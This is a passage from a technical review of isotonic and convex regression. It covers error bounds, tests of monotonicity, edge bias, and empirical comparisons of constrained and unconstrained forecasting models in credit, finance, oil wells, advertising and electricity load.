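Let y be the list of observed values, μ the list of true values and f the isotonic fit. Suppose μ is monotone. Now move the fit a small fraction t of the way towards μ. The result, f + t(μ − f), is an average of two monotone lists, so it is monotone too and cannot be closer to the data than f is. Its squared distance from the data is

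$$\|y-f\|^2-2t\,(y-f)\cdot(\mu-f)+t^2\|\mu-f\|^2$$

For small t the last term is negligible, so the product (y − f)·(μ − f) cannot be positive. Guntuboyina and Sen use this condition to characterise every least-squares fit over a closed convex set. It gives

$$\|y-\mu\|^2=\|y-f\|^2+\|f-\mu\|^2-2(y-f)\cdot(\mu-f)\ \ge\ \|y-f\|^2+\|f-\mu\|^2$$

The fit is therefore at least as close to the truth as the data are, and the guaranteed gain is larger the more the constraint moves the data. If the true values behind the five points were (1, 3, 4, 5, 7), the squared distance from the truth would be 18 for the data and 2 for the fit (1, 4, 4, 4, 7), a gain of 16 compared with the guaranteed 8.

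The proof makes no assumption about the noise, which may be large, skewed or correlated. It requires only that the average of any two permitted lists is also permitted, so it covers convex fits and partial orders too. It does not cover unimodal regression with an unknown turning point. In the earlier example with data (0, 1, 0), a program may return (0, ½, ½). If the truth is (1, 1, 0), its squared distance is 1 from the data and 1.5 from the fit.

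*Isotonic and Convex Regression* simulates a queue in which the average waiting time falls as the server gets faster. An isotonic fit reduced the mean squared error of the raw averages from 0.2743 to 0.0596. In a similar simulation, a convex fit reduced the error from 0.0554 to 0.0132.

The guarantee covers only the observed predictor values, while a forecast is usually made at a new value. It also compares the fit with the raw data, which few forecasters would use as their model. A good smooth model may be much closer to the truth than either the fit or the data.

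The same proof helps with the second gap because it also holds when y contains the fitted values of a smooth model instead of raw data. If the truth is monotone, applying isotonic regression to those values never moves them further from the truth at the observed points.

### Error rates with one predictor

To compare a constrained fit with other models, a forecaster needs to know how large its error is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and V the total rise of the true values from the first observation to the last. If the errors are independent with equal variance, Guntuboyina and Sen report that the risk of the isotonic fit is at most

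$$C\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{n}\right)^{2/3}+C\,\frac{\sigma^2\log(en)}{n}$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on the data. The first term, which equals $C\sigma^{4/3}V^{2/3}n^{-2/3}$, usually dominates. With n = 1,000 and σ = V = 1 it is 0.01 times the constant.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing noise against bias. Averaging k neighbouring observations reduces the noise to about σ/√k, but the truth rises by about Vk/n over those observations, which biases the estimate. The two errors are equal when $k=(\sigma n/V)^{2/3}$. In the example, k is 100 and the squared error is about 1/100. Isotonic regression sets its block lengths from the data and achieves this rate without needing σ or V as inputs. For a wide range of V, no method can achieve a better rate over all monotone functions with total rise V.

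When the true relationship is linear, a fitted straight line has a risk of 2σ²/n, or 0.002 in the example. Eight times as many observations would divide that risk by eight, but the isotonic bound by only four.

H. D. Brunk's 1970 limit theorem gives an idea of the constant. When the true function is a straight line, the theorem implies a squared error of about $0.66\,(\sigma^2V/n)^{2/3}$ away from the ends of the data. In the example this is 0.0066, about three times the risk of fitting a straight line. The average over all points is higher because the fit is worse near the ends.

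But the true curve is rarely an exact line. If the best line differs from it by a root-mean-square distance of 0.1, the line's risk is 0.012, and more observations cannot bring it below 0.01. That difference is a tenth of the noise level and hard to see in a plot, but at this sample size it removes most or all of the line's advantage.

### Truths with few steps

The error falls faster if the true function is flat except for a few jumps, as when demand depends only on which of three price bands applies. For a truth with k flat pieces and normally distributed errors, the risk is at most

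$$\frac{\sigma^2k}{n}\log\frac{en}{k}$$

This bound does not depend on the height of the jumps. With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, it is 0.014 for a single jump of any size. For a jump of 10, the first term of the general bound is 0.046 times its constant. A forecaster who knew where the jump was could average the observations on each side and get a risk of 0.002, so not knowing the location raises the risk by a factor of at most about seven.

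When the truth is constant, isotonic regression unavoidably has a larger error than the plain average, because it fits small rises in the noise. If the errors are normal, its risk is exactly $\sigma^2(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n)/n$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and n = 1,000, that is 0.0075, against 0.001 for the plain average.

Shang (2026), in *On the Instance-Specific Sharp Rates for Constrained Least Squares Estimators*, found a formula that covers steps, slopes and any mixture of them. For observation i, let $k_i^+$ be the largest number of observations, counting from i to the right, over which the truth rises by no more than $\sigma/\sqrt{k_i^+}$, and let $k_i^-$ be the same to the left. Then the risk is between a fixed fraction of

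$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac1{k_i^+}+\frac1{k_i^-}\right)$$

and ten times this amount, for any monotone truth, any noise level and any n, provided the noise is independent and normal. Earlier lower bounds held only in special cases. One that Sourav Chatterjee derived in 2014 became zero as soon as two neighbouring true values were equal.

Shape constraints help most when the data are dense relative to the slope, so that the truth rises by only a small amount v from each observation to the next. Shang's formula gives three regimes for v. If v is below about $\sigma(\log n/n)^{3/2}$, which in the example means a total rise of less than about 0.57, the risk has the same order as for a constant truth. Between that threshold and σ, the risk grows as $\sigma^{4/3}v^{2/3}$. Once v exceeds σ, the risk has the same order as that of the raw data, because neighbouring observations are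 mostly in the right order and the constraint rarely changes them.

### Several predictors

With several predictors the error falls much more slowly. In *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied functions with values between −1 and 1 that are nondecreasing in each of d predictors, with noise of variance 1. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case risk of the isotonic fit is about $n^{-1/d}$ for two or more predictors on a grid, and no other method has a lower worst-case risk.

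The partial order causes this. On a 100 by 100 grid, the 100 cells on the diagonal where one input rises as the other falls are not comparable with one another. The true function can go up or down from one of these cells to the next without violating the order, so only a cell's own observation carries information about the function's fine detail there. These cells are 1% of the grid, which is $n^{-1/2}$ for n = 10,000. In d dimensions the share is roughly $n^{-1/d}$.

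Convexity is a stronger requirement than monotonicity, and the error falls faster. With one predictor, the risk of a convex fit falls as $n^{-4/5}$. If the true function consists of a few straight pieces, the risk falls almost as fast as $1/n$, according to *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013). The V-shaped relation between load and temperature is close to this case.

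With several predictors, the risk of least squares over convex functions with limited values and slopes falls as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ for up to three predictors and about $n^{-1/2}$ for four. From five predictors on it falls only as about $n^{-2/d}$, although other methods can achieve $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Senapati and Blanchet attribute this result to Gil Kur and co-authors. At n = 1,000, without constants and logarithms, the rates are:

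| Predictors | Monotone, least squares | Convex, least squares | Convex, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The table is a better guide to how fast the error shrinks as n grows than to its size, because the upper bound by Han and colleagues contains a factor of log⁴ n, which is about 2,300 at n = 1,000. The exponents imply that a forecaster needs about 32 times as much data to halve the risk of a monotone fit with five predictors.

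With several predictors, an isotonic fit benefits less from a simple true function than it does with one predictor. Han and colleagues prove that even if the true function is constant, the risk of the isotonic fit cannot fall faster than about $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ the number of predictors. For five predictors and 1,000 observations, this rate is 0.063, whereas the plain average has a risk of 0.001.

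A sum of monotone functions, one per predictor, restores the rate $n^{-2/3}$, with a constant that depends on the number of predictors. If the true effects are not additive, the error eventually stops falling as the sample grows, but with five or more predictors this may happen only with a sample far larger than the one available. For convex fits, the maximum of a limited number of planes can come close to the best possible rate, though no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best planes quickly. Senapati and Blanchet mention a 2022 method by Kur and Eli Putterman that comes close to the best rate in polynomial time by combining local linear fits.

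### When the constraint is false

Suppose the true values at three predictor values are (0, 2, 0) and a forecaster requires a nondecreasing fit. The nearest nondecreasing list is (0, 1, 1). As the forecaster collects more observations at each point, their averages approach (0, 2, 0) and the fit approaches (0, 1, 1), so its mean squared error against the true values approaches (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 rather than zero.

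Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the fit to the averages is at least as close to the truth's projection as the averages are to the truth. As the averages approach the truth, the fit therefore always approaches that projection, which is the permitted list closest to the truth.

A slightly false constraint costs little at first. Guntuboyina and Sen give a bound that holds for any truth, monotone or not. With normal errors, the risk is at most

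$$\frac1n\|\mu-\theta\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2k(\theta)}{n}\log\frac{en}{k(\theta)}$$

for every nondecreasing list θ, where k(θ) is its number of flat pieces. Suppose the truth falls by 0.2 halfway through the data and is otherwise flat. If θ is constant at the middle level, the first term is 0.01 at every sample size. With σ = 1, the second term is 0.056 for 100 observations, 0.0079 for 1,000 and 0.0001 for 100,000. In the small sample the noise matters more than the false constraint. In the large one nearly all the error comes from the constraint, and a forecaster with that much data could have estimated the fall accurately.

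### Testing a constraint before use

The size of the noise determines whether a fall in the data is evidence against an increasing true function. In the five-point data, y falls from 6 at x = 2 to 2 at x = 4. The difference between two observations has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. If σ is 2, the fall of 4 is only 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable, especially for the largest fall in the data. If σ is 0.5, it is 5.7 standard deviations, and the constraint is almost certainly false.

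Formal tests check for all possible falls in the curve at once. One approach fits the curve with and without the constraint and measures the distance between the two fits. *Central limit theorems for the $L_p$-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018) compares a smoothed monotone fit with a kernel fit, which averages nearby observations. The test rejects the constraint if the distance exceeds a threshold, which it sets with a bootstrap. It generates many artificial data sets from a curve that satisfies the constraint, calculates the distance for each, and uses a high percentile of these distances as the threshold.

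A second approach to testing monotonicity uses cumulative sums, because the cumulative sum of a function that never rises is concave. The test in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) compares the data's cumulative sum with the lowest concave curve above it on many subintervals, and rejects monotonicity if the gap is too large on any of them. To test for an increasing relation, the analyst reverses the sign of the data. The test needs no bootstrap or smoothing parameter, and its chance of rejecting a true constraint stays below the chosen level at any sample size.

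The analyst also has to decide which observations to compare when testing for monotonicity. A test can detect a narrow dip only by comparing nearby observations, and a long, gentle decline only by comparing distant ones. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) computes a standardised statistic for each of many weightings of the data and uses the largest. But each added weighting raises the threshold for rejecting monotonicity, which makes the test less sensitive to violations that a smaller set would have found.

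A test for time series must allow for dependence between observations. The test in Rohan Sen's *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints* (2025) first estimates a smooth curve without the constraint. It then checks whether the curve's negative slopes, at points the analyst chose in advance, are jointly larger in size than chance would explain, after accounting for correlation over time. The threshold is set for the case in which all the true slopes are zero, which is the hardest to distinguish from a violation.

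Sen applied the test to the traditional theory that investors earn a higher premium for holding US Treasury bills with longer maturities. In data from 1973 to 2001, Sen found evidence against an increasing premium only at the longest maturities. When the model also included the current short-term interest rate, the test rejected the theory at maturities of five to eight months as well, whether rates were low, medium or high. So whether a monotone effect is plausible can depend on the other predictors in the model. In share returns, many of the apparent violations were not statistically significant.

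A test that does not reject a shape constraint gives only weak support for it, because with little data the test may miss even large violations. The test is most useful alongside a reason to expect the shape and a comparison of forecasts on later data.

### Errors at the ends of the range

The rates above are for the error averaged over all observations, but many forecasts depend on the fitted value at one end. By the max-min formula, the last fitted value of an isotonic fit is the largest average among all stretches of data that end at the last observation. One of these stretches is the last observation alone, so the fitted value is never below it. With normal noise, the last observation has a 16% chance of being more than σ above its true value, and the last fitted value is then also more than σ too high, however many observations came before. The isotonic fit is therefore inconsistent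 at the ends of the range.

The error at each end also usually goes in one direction. If the true trend is flat and the noise is independent and symmetric, the last fitted value is at or below the truth only if all of these averages are. With 1,000 observations this has a probability of about 1.8%, so the fit is too high at the right end about 98% of the time, and too low at the left end equally often. If an increasing trend has levelled off, a forecaster who carries the last fitted value forward will usually forecast too high.

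The simplest remedy is to read the fit slightly inside the range of the data instead of at its end. *Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) studies this for estimates of a jump at a cutoff, where the data on each side end. With the predictor scaled to run from 0 to 1, reading the fit at a distance of $n^{-1/3}$ from the end restores the usual rate of convergence. For 1,000 observations, that distance is a tenth of the range. If the true curve is still rising there, the forecast will be somewhat too low.

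Another remedy is the penalty λ(fₙ − f₁) described earlier, which in effect lowers the last observation by λ. This lowers the average of the last m observations by λ/m, which is the full λ for a single observation but almost nothing for a long stretch. With λ = 3σ, the last observation alone would need an error of more than 4σ, instead of σ, to make the fitted value σ too high. *Isotonic and Convex Regression* reports a 2015 proof by Wu and co-authors that a penalty of this kind makes the fit consistent at the ends. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* uses the same correction for nearly-isotonic regression, where the penalty on decreases does not correct a last observation that is too high.

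Eunji Lim, who wrote the review, proposed penalising the steepest slope instead. This fit is also consistent at the ends, and its error there shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/3}$. The forecaster has to tune whichever penalty they use.

Convex fits have the same weakness more severely, because their slopes at the ends are also unbounded. *Overfitting Reduction in Convex Regression* (2024) extends this result to several predictors, where it affects more of the forecasts because more points are near an edge. With five independent, evenly spread predictors, 41% of points are within 5% of either end of the range on at least one of them. The weakness at the edges is also why the risk bounds for convex fits in the table require limits on the function. *Multivariate convex regression* (2016) shows that some limit of this kind is necessary. The slope limits and slope penalties described earlier for computing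 convex fits are therefore useful even when computing time is no concern. Lim proved that with a suitable penalty on the steepest slope, both the fitted values and the slopes converge over the whole range, including the edges.

### Dependent data

Most of these rates assume independent errors, which are rare in forecasting. The projection guarantee still holds, but averaging neighbouring observations removes less noise if their errors are similar. Suppose the predictor is time, and the correlation between errors is 0.9 at one time step apart and decays geometrically as the gap grows. The variance of a long average is then about 19 times as large as with independent errors. Replacing σ² with 19σ² in the general bound makes its first term about seven times as large.

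The effect is often weaker when the predictor is temperature or price, because observations with similar values may be months apart. Persistent weather reduces this advantage, because many observations with similar temperatures are then also close in time.

Some series have long-range dependence, meaning that the correlations between their errors fade so slowly that they add up to infinity. The average of k such errors approaches zero more slowly than 1/√k, and the isotonic fit of a trend also converges more slowly than it would with independent errors. *Invariance principles for linear processes with application to isotonic regression* (2009) gives the winter index of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure, and daily exchange rates between the US dollar and the Deutsche Mark as examples of series with long-range dependence and a monotone trend.

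Fokianos, Leucht and Neumann (2017) derive a convergence rate for the integrated $L^1$ error of isotonic regression in models closer to those that forecasters use (*On Integrated $L^1$ Convergence Rate of an Isotonic Regression Estimator*). The predictors may include past values of the series and a time trend, and they may be dependent over time if the dependence fades quickly enough. With one predictor, the estimator is ordinary isotonic regression. With several, it averages over rectangular boxes instead of the irregular regions of the least-squares fit. The fitted value at a point is a maximum over lower corners, and a minimum over upper corners, of the average response in the box between them.

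The average absolute error of this estimator is of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where d counts only the continuous predictors and the trend. Whole-number predictors, such as yesterday's number of cases, do not slow the rate, because each value recurs often enough to be estimated separately. For 1,000 observations, the rate is 0.10 with one continuous predictor and 0.18 with two.

The theorem requires the error in each period to have mean zero given everything that happened before, so it allows dependent predictors but not persistent errors. If a load model's errors carry over from one hour to the next, the theorem does not apply until the model includes enough past values to remove that pattern.

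The theorem also leaves out a strip along the edges. For 1,000 observations and two continuous predictors, it excludes the lowest and highest fifth of each predictor, which leaves about 36% of the observations if the predictors are independent. If time is one of the predictors, the next period always lies outside the region the theorem covers.

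## Forecast accuracy with and without monotonicity constraints

If the true relationship is monotone, a constrained fit is closer to it than the raw data are. But in practice, forecasters choose between a constrained model and a flexible model without the constraint, and for boosted trees or neural networks, theory does not establish which will predict better. Paired tests train the same kind of model with and without the constraint on the same data and compare the two on held-out cases. For forecasting, the held-out cases should come later than the training data, but few published tests meet this condition.

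### Boosted trees for credit default

Lenders estimating the probability that a borrower will default often know the direction of an effect. More missed payments, for example, should not lower the estimated risk. Koklev measured how building such knowledge into boosted trees affects their accuracy, using five public data sets and the libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each of the 15 combinations of data set and library, Koklev trained a constrained and an unconstrained model on the same cases and tuned both over the same grid of up to 625 settings.

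The main measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Koklev reports changes relative to the unconstrained model, so a fall in AUC from 0.800 to 0.792 is a loss of 1%. The ranges below cover the three libraries, and negative numbers mean that the constraint improved the forecasts:

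| Data set | Training cases | Constrained predictors | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% |
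| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% |

Koklev resampled the test cases 1,000 times to calculate 95% intervals. Ten of the 15 AUC losses were clearly above zero, but none of the AUC gains were. The only clear improvement in the table is a 0.2% lower Brier score for CatBoost on the Lending Club loans. Koklev split each data set into training and test cases only once, so the intervals do not measure how much the results would vary with a different split.

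Only the Lending Club test set comes from a later period than its training data. Koklev trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, and the constraint reduced AUC by about 0.1%. Koklev divided the other four data sets at random, so their training and test cases come from the same period. A temporary irregularity appears in both parts, and the unconstrained model gains accuracy by fitting it, though the irregularity may be gone in later data. Random splits may therefore overstate how much accuracy a forecaster loses by adding a constraint. The Lending Club result isn't enough to confirm this, because that data set is also the largest and has the fewest constraints.

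In the Taiwan data, the unconstrained XGBoost model sometimes estimated a lower risk for a longer repayment delay. Koklev calls these dips spurious. But the constraints lowered AUC on held-out accounts with all three libraries, so either some of the patterns they removed were real in that period or constrained training lost accuracy in another way.

### The expensive constraints in the bankruptcy data

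The Polish data contain financial ratios for about 10,500 companies, 4.7% of which went bankrupt. Forecasting 4.7% for every company would give a Brier score of 0.045, so for any model that beats this simple forecast, a 12.9% rise in the score adds at most about 0.006. The constraints still made it harder to find the companies that failed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures the share of real bankruptcies among flagged companies over a range of cutoffs, fell by 14 to 16%. This area depends only on how the model ranks companies, so at least part of the loss in accuracy came from worse ranking. The Brier score, which Koklev treats as a measure of calibration, also depends on how well the model separates failing companies from healthy ones.

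Koklev suggests that the AUC loss from monotonicity constraints depends on the number of constrained predictors relative to the sample size. The bankruptcy and German credit data have almost the same ratio, 5.6 and 5.7 constrained predictors per 1,000 training cases, but the average AUC loss on the German data was only 0.3%. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the German test set has just 300 borrowers and the interval for XGBoost extends to a loss of 3.2%. The share of constrained predictors does not explain the loss either, since it was 64% in the bankruptcy data and 60% in Give Me Some Credit, where the AUC loss was about a tenth as large.

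A true constraint should help more in a small sample, because there is more noise for it to remove. The loss therefore suggests that some of the 41 constraints were false. For example, a high ratio of profit to assets usually indicates a healthy company, but it can also mean that the company has sold or written off most of its assets. The training algorithm may also be responsible. A boosted tree limits later leaf values after each split on a constrained predictor, and with 41 such predictors these limits affect much of the tree. An analyst could separate the two explanations by removing the constraints a few at a time.

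### Constraints with the sign reversed

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for instance, a higher income could only raise the estimated risk. The AUC losses were:

| Data set | Expected sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German consumer credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
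| Lending Club loans | 0.1% | 9.7% |

If the unconstrained AUC were 0.85, a 21.2% loss would reduce it to 0.67. A reversed constraint made the Lending Club model less accurate even with 829,347 training loans, because more data do not remove the error that a false constraint causes.

The closest nondecreasing fit to a falling relation is flat, so reversing a constraint has nearly the same effect as deleting the predictor. The loss therefore mostly measures how much the model relied on the constrained predictors. Koklev takes the gap between the two columns as support for the chosen signs. The gap shows that the signs were right on average, but not that the effects were monotone throughout. A predictor that lowers risk over most of its range but raises it at the top would also do much better with the expected sign than with the reversed one.

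In the bankruptcy data, reversing the signs of the constraints made the loss only about 1.6 times as large. The expected signs were not much better than their opposites, which fits the suspicion that many of these ratios do not have a monotone effect. A forecaster can run the same check before using a constraint, and has reason to drop it if the expected sign causes a clear loss and the reversed sign is not much worse.

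### Sign restrictions on forecasts of stock returns

Financial economists have tested a simpler monotonicity constraint, which restricts the sign of a regression slope. The equity premium, the return on shares in excess of the return on riskless bonds, averages around 6 to 9% a year in developed countries, according to *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024). Many researchers have tried to forecast it with regressions on variables such as the dividend yield, but Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch argued that these regressions forecast worse than the average of past premiums.

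Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, showed that many regressions that predict excess stock returns beat the historical average once the forecaster imposes weak restrictions. The slope must have the sign that theory predicts, and the forecast premium cannot be negative. Each regression uses past data to predict later returns.

When the estimated slope has the wrong sign, the restricted line is flat, so the forecast is the historical average, which is the benchmark. The restriction therefore keeps the forecaster from using the worst regressions.

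Restricting the sign of a slope is useful because returns are so noisy that a regression often estimates the wrong sign. If the standard error of a slope estimate is as large as the true slope, the estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. With the same noise and far more data, such errors would be rare and the restriction would hardly matter.

Campbell and Thompson found that the restricted regressions explain only a small share of the variation in returns, but that this share is still valuable to investors. A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an investor holds shares in proportion to their expected excess return. Let S be the average premium divided by the standard deviation of returns, and R² the share of the variance that the forecast explains. Using the forecast raises the investor's average excess return by the factor

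$$\frac{S^2+R^2}{S^2\,(1-R^2)}$$

With an average premium of 0.5% a month and a standard deviation of 4.5%, the squared Sharpe ratio S² is only 0.012. An R² of 0.005 then raises the average excess return by about 41%. This assumes that the investor knows the true relation, and part of the extra return compensates for taking more risk when the forecast is high.

Later work gave more support to the restrictions than to the predictors. In a 2008 working paper, Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov built the same two restrictions into a Bayesian method, which updates its estimates as each new observation arrives. The restrictions significantly reduced bias and estimation error in the coefficients. But according to *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions*, a 2024 review by Goyal and co-authors still found the historical average hard to beat, which implies that few variables,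 if any, predict the average premium. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) also reports that follow-up studies confirmed the weak out-of-sample performance of most methods, and that the debate is likely impossible to settle.

A sign restriction removes implausible estimates but can't add information that the predictor lacks. Poor results over a few years don't prove that a predictor is useless. In an earlier version of *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson showed that a variable with a real and stable effect is quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period.

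### Making a finished forecast monotone

A forecaster can also leave the model unconstrained and apply isotonic regression to its forecasts. Abraha and Lucet (2026), in *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting*, tested this on more than 35,000 oil and gas wells in British Columbia, Alberta and Pennsylvania. A well's production normally declines, and operators use forecasts to decide when to close it. The models had to predict the last 80% of a well's producing life from the first 20%, typically about two years of data.

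Abraha and Lucet built a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy curve and removes the noise in steps. They applied the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to each generated curve to make it monotone. As a comparison, they applied the same algorithm to the finished forecasts of other models, including PatchTST, a neural network of the transformer type. Each forecast came from five trained models. The mean squared errors, on a scale where each well's output runs from 0 to 1, were:

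| Forecast | British Columbia | Alberta | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, unconstrained | 0.01713 | 0.01724 | 0.00913 |
| Diffusion model, monotone | 0.01714 | 0.01726 | 0.00917 |
| PatchTST, unconstrained | 0.01619 | 0.01629 | 0.00910 |
| PatchTST, monotone | 0.01620 | 0.01631 | 0.00910 |

Across all the models, the effect of the monotonicity constraint on squared error ranged from a 0.33% reduction to a 0.51% increase. The unconstrained models gave a strictly monotone forecast for at most 1.5% of wells, but the rises they predicted were tiny, so removing them can change the error only slightly. For the median well, the largest one-step rise in the diffusion model's forecast was 0.003 to 0.005, while the full forecast fell by about 0.3.

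Output rose at some point in the forecast window for at least 99.9% of test wells, because operators close wells for a time, repair them and reopen them. Abraha and Lucet applied isotonic regression to each well's actual output to find the best possible monotone curve. Its error was about 30% of the error of their own forecasts. The monotonicity constraint was false but barely reduced accuracy here, because the models could not predict these rises from the early data. The median largest rise in real output was about forty times the size of the rises in the forecasts. An operator who plans a repair could predict the rise that follows, and the constraint would then remove useful information.

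The test only partly resembles a real forecast. Abraha and Lucet split the data by well, not by date, so the training wells can include output from the same years as the test period. They measured time as a share of each well's whole producing life and scaled output by each well's full range, neither of which an operator knows after two years. Both versions of a model share these advantages, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the error levels.

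### Predicting beyond the training range

A constraint could help most where there are no data, because it rules out some of the errors a model can make. The advertising data of Peng and colleagues include a test of this. For each campaign, the model predicts impressions, the number of times users see an advertisement, and the number of people it reaches. Both should rise with the price the advertiser is willing to pay and with the length of the campaign. Peng and colleagues simulated the counts by taking recorded sequences of advertisements shown to real users and counting how often a new advertisement could replace a cheaper one.

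The test set contained the campaigns with both a high price and a long duration, and the models trained on the rest. The data have no division by date, so this is a test of extrapolation to larger campaigns and not to a later period. The mean absolute errors were:

| Model | Error in impressions | Error in reach | Pairs of impression forecasts in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees without constraints | 442,453 | 779 | 61% |
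| Neural network with a penalty on violations | 16,227 | 444 | 31% |
| Four neural networks with no violations in the test | 10,298 to 15,314 | 260 to 430 | 0% |

The boosted trees' error was about 43 times that of the best network, but most of that gap probably has little to do with monotonicity. The trees have no training cases for expensive, long campaigns, so they reuse values from smaller ones. Monotone boosted trees would have the same weakness. The network with the penalty broke the expected order in 31% of pairs but was still 27 times as accurate as the trees.

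The four networks that kept the order all had smaller errors than the one that did not, which gives some support for the constraint. However, the five designs also differ in other ways, and Peng and colleagues did not include a neural network without any constraint.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, compared constrained and unconstrained recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one period at a time and keep a running summary of it. Each network predicted a yes-or-no risk event from 24 periods of exposure, such as how much of a credit limit a customer uses. Tan simulated the data under five rules for how exposure affects risk, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test sequences per rule, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

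Tan's monotone network tracks two summaries of past values, the highest so far and an average weighted towards recent periods. Its AUC was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0038 higher than those of two unconstrained networks, a plain recurrent network and the more elaborate LSTM. The constraint therefore sacrificed little or no accuracy, though the rules in the simulation used the same two summaries as the network. A more generic monotone recurrent network, which lacks this structure, had a lower AUC than both unconstrained networks under all five rules, by 0.004 to 0.021.

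Tan then multiplied all test exposures by up to eight while leaving the outcomes unchanged. Under the rule that uses both summaries, the AUC was:

| Model | Original exposures | Exposures multiplied by eight |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone recurrent network | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| LSTM, unconstrained | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Plain recurrent network, unconstrained | 0.852 | 0.736 |
| Monotone model of five fixed summaries | 0.843 | 0.843 |

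The monotone network lost less accuracy than the unconstrained networks, and the simplest monotone model, which uses only the sum, mean, maximum, minimum and last value of each sequence, lost none. Multiplying every exposure by eight multiplies each of these summaries by eight, so the order of the cases hardly changes. The choice of predictors can therefore matter as much as the constraint when conditions move outside the training range. In the same kind of stress test, Tan found that monotone boosted trees gave many cases identical scores because their forecasts stop rising at the edge of the training data.

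### Why WeaKL's load forecasts are a different case

None of the load forecasts by Doumèche and colleagues had to be monotone in any predictor, so their results are not evidence for monotonicity constraints. The researchers use the term "shape constraints" for additive structure and for updates after a sudden change.

The winning entry in a competition to forecast an unnamed country's electricity load one day ahead after the first Covid-19 lockdowns had a mean absolute error of 10.9 gigawatts. On the same data, WeaKL reduced the error to 10.5 with the same predictors and additive effects, and to 9.9, 9% below the winner, with a new choice of predictors and smoothing settings. The winning model was also additive and updated over time, so the gain came from a better version of the same approach.

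The updating works by letting each effect grow or shrink over time:

$$f(t,x)=h_0(t)+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(1+h_k(t)\bigr)\,g_k(x_k)$$

The functions $g_k$ are the effects in normal times, and the functions $h_k$ change slowly as new data arrive. In a second test, Doumèche and colleagues trained models on French load data from January 2013 to September 2022 and evaluated them on the following winter, when high prices had cut demand by about 10%. The root mean squared errors were 2.3 gigawatts for an existing additive model, 1.95 for WeaKL with the same additive formula and 1.14 for WeaKL with updating. Without updating, the model kept forecasting too much demand.

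A forecaster could add monotonicity constraints to such a model where they make sense, for example to the effect of the previous day's load. An effect that is nondecreasing in normal times stays nondecreasing as long as $1+h_k(t)$ is not negative. To find out whether the constraint helps, the forecaster would have to compare two versions of the model that differ only in the constraint.

### When constraints helped, did nothing or hurt

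The results depend on how the test was set up as well as on the constraint:

| Test | Test data later than training data? | Effect of the constraint on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, sign restrictions | yes | small improvement |
| Lending Club loans | yes | almost none |
| Other four credit data sets | no | AUC from 0.5% better to 2.9% worse |
| Oil and gas wells | within each well, but not across wells | squared error from 0.3% better to 0.5% worse |
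| Simulated risk events | no dates | almost none, less damage under stress |
| Simulated advertising | no dates, larger campaigns | some improvement likely, size unclear |

Constraints improved forecasts most clearly where the data were very noisy, the model was simple and theory gave a credible sign for the effect. A correct constraint helps less as the data grow, because the unconstrained model learns the direction from them, which is probably why the constraints made so little difference on the two largest credit data sets. More data do not make a wrong constraint less harmful, as the results with reversed signs show.

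The number of constrained predictors matters mainly because each constraint adds an assumption that may be false. A forecaster with 64 candidate predictors may be sure of the direction for five of them and only fairly sure for the rest. Koklev advises constraining the predictors with the strongest justification and leaving ambiguous ones free, such as age, since risk can be high for both young and old borrowers.

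Evidence on extrapolation is the most limited. In the advertising and risk tests, the form of the model had a larger effect than the constraint, which sets only a lower bound on the forecast for a larger campaign or a higher exposure.

### Accuracy and usability

A forecast can be accurate on average and still make little sense to the person who uses it. In the advertising test, the boosted trees often predicted fewer impressions for a longer campaign or a higher price. An advertiser comparing two plans would see the contradiction. A lender has a similar problem if a model assigns a lower risk to a borrower after another missed payment. Small contradictions barely affect the average error, so the forecaster has to count them separately.

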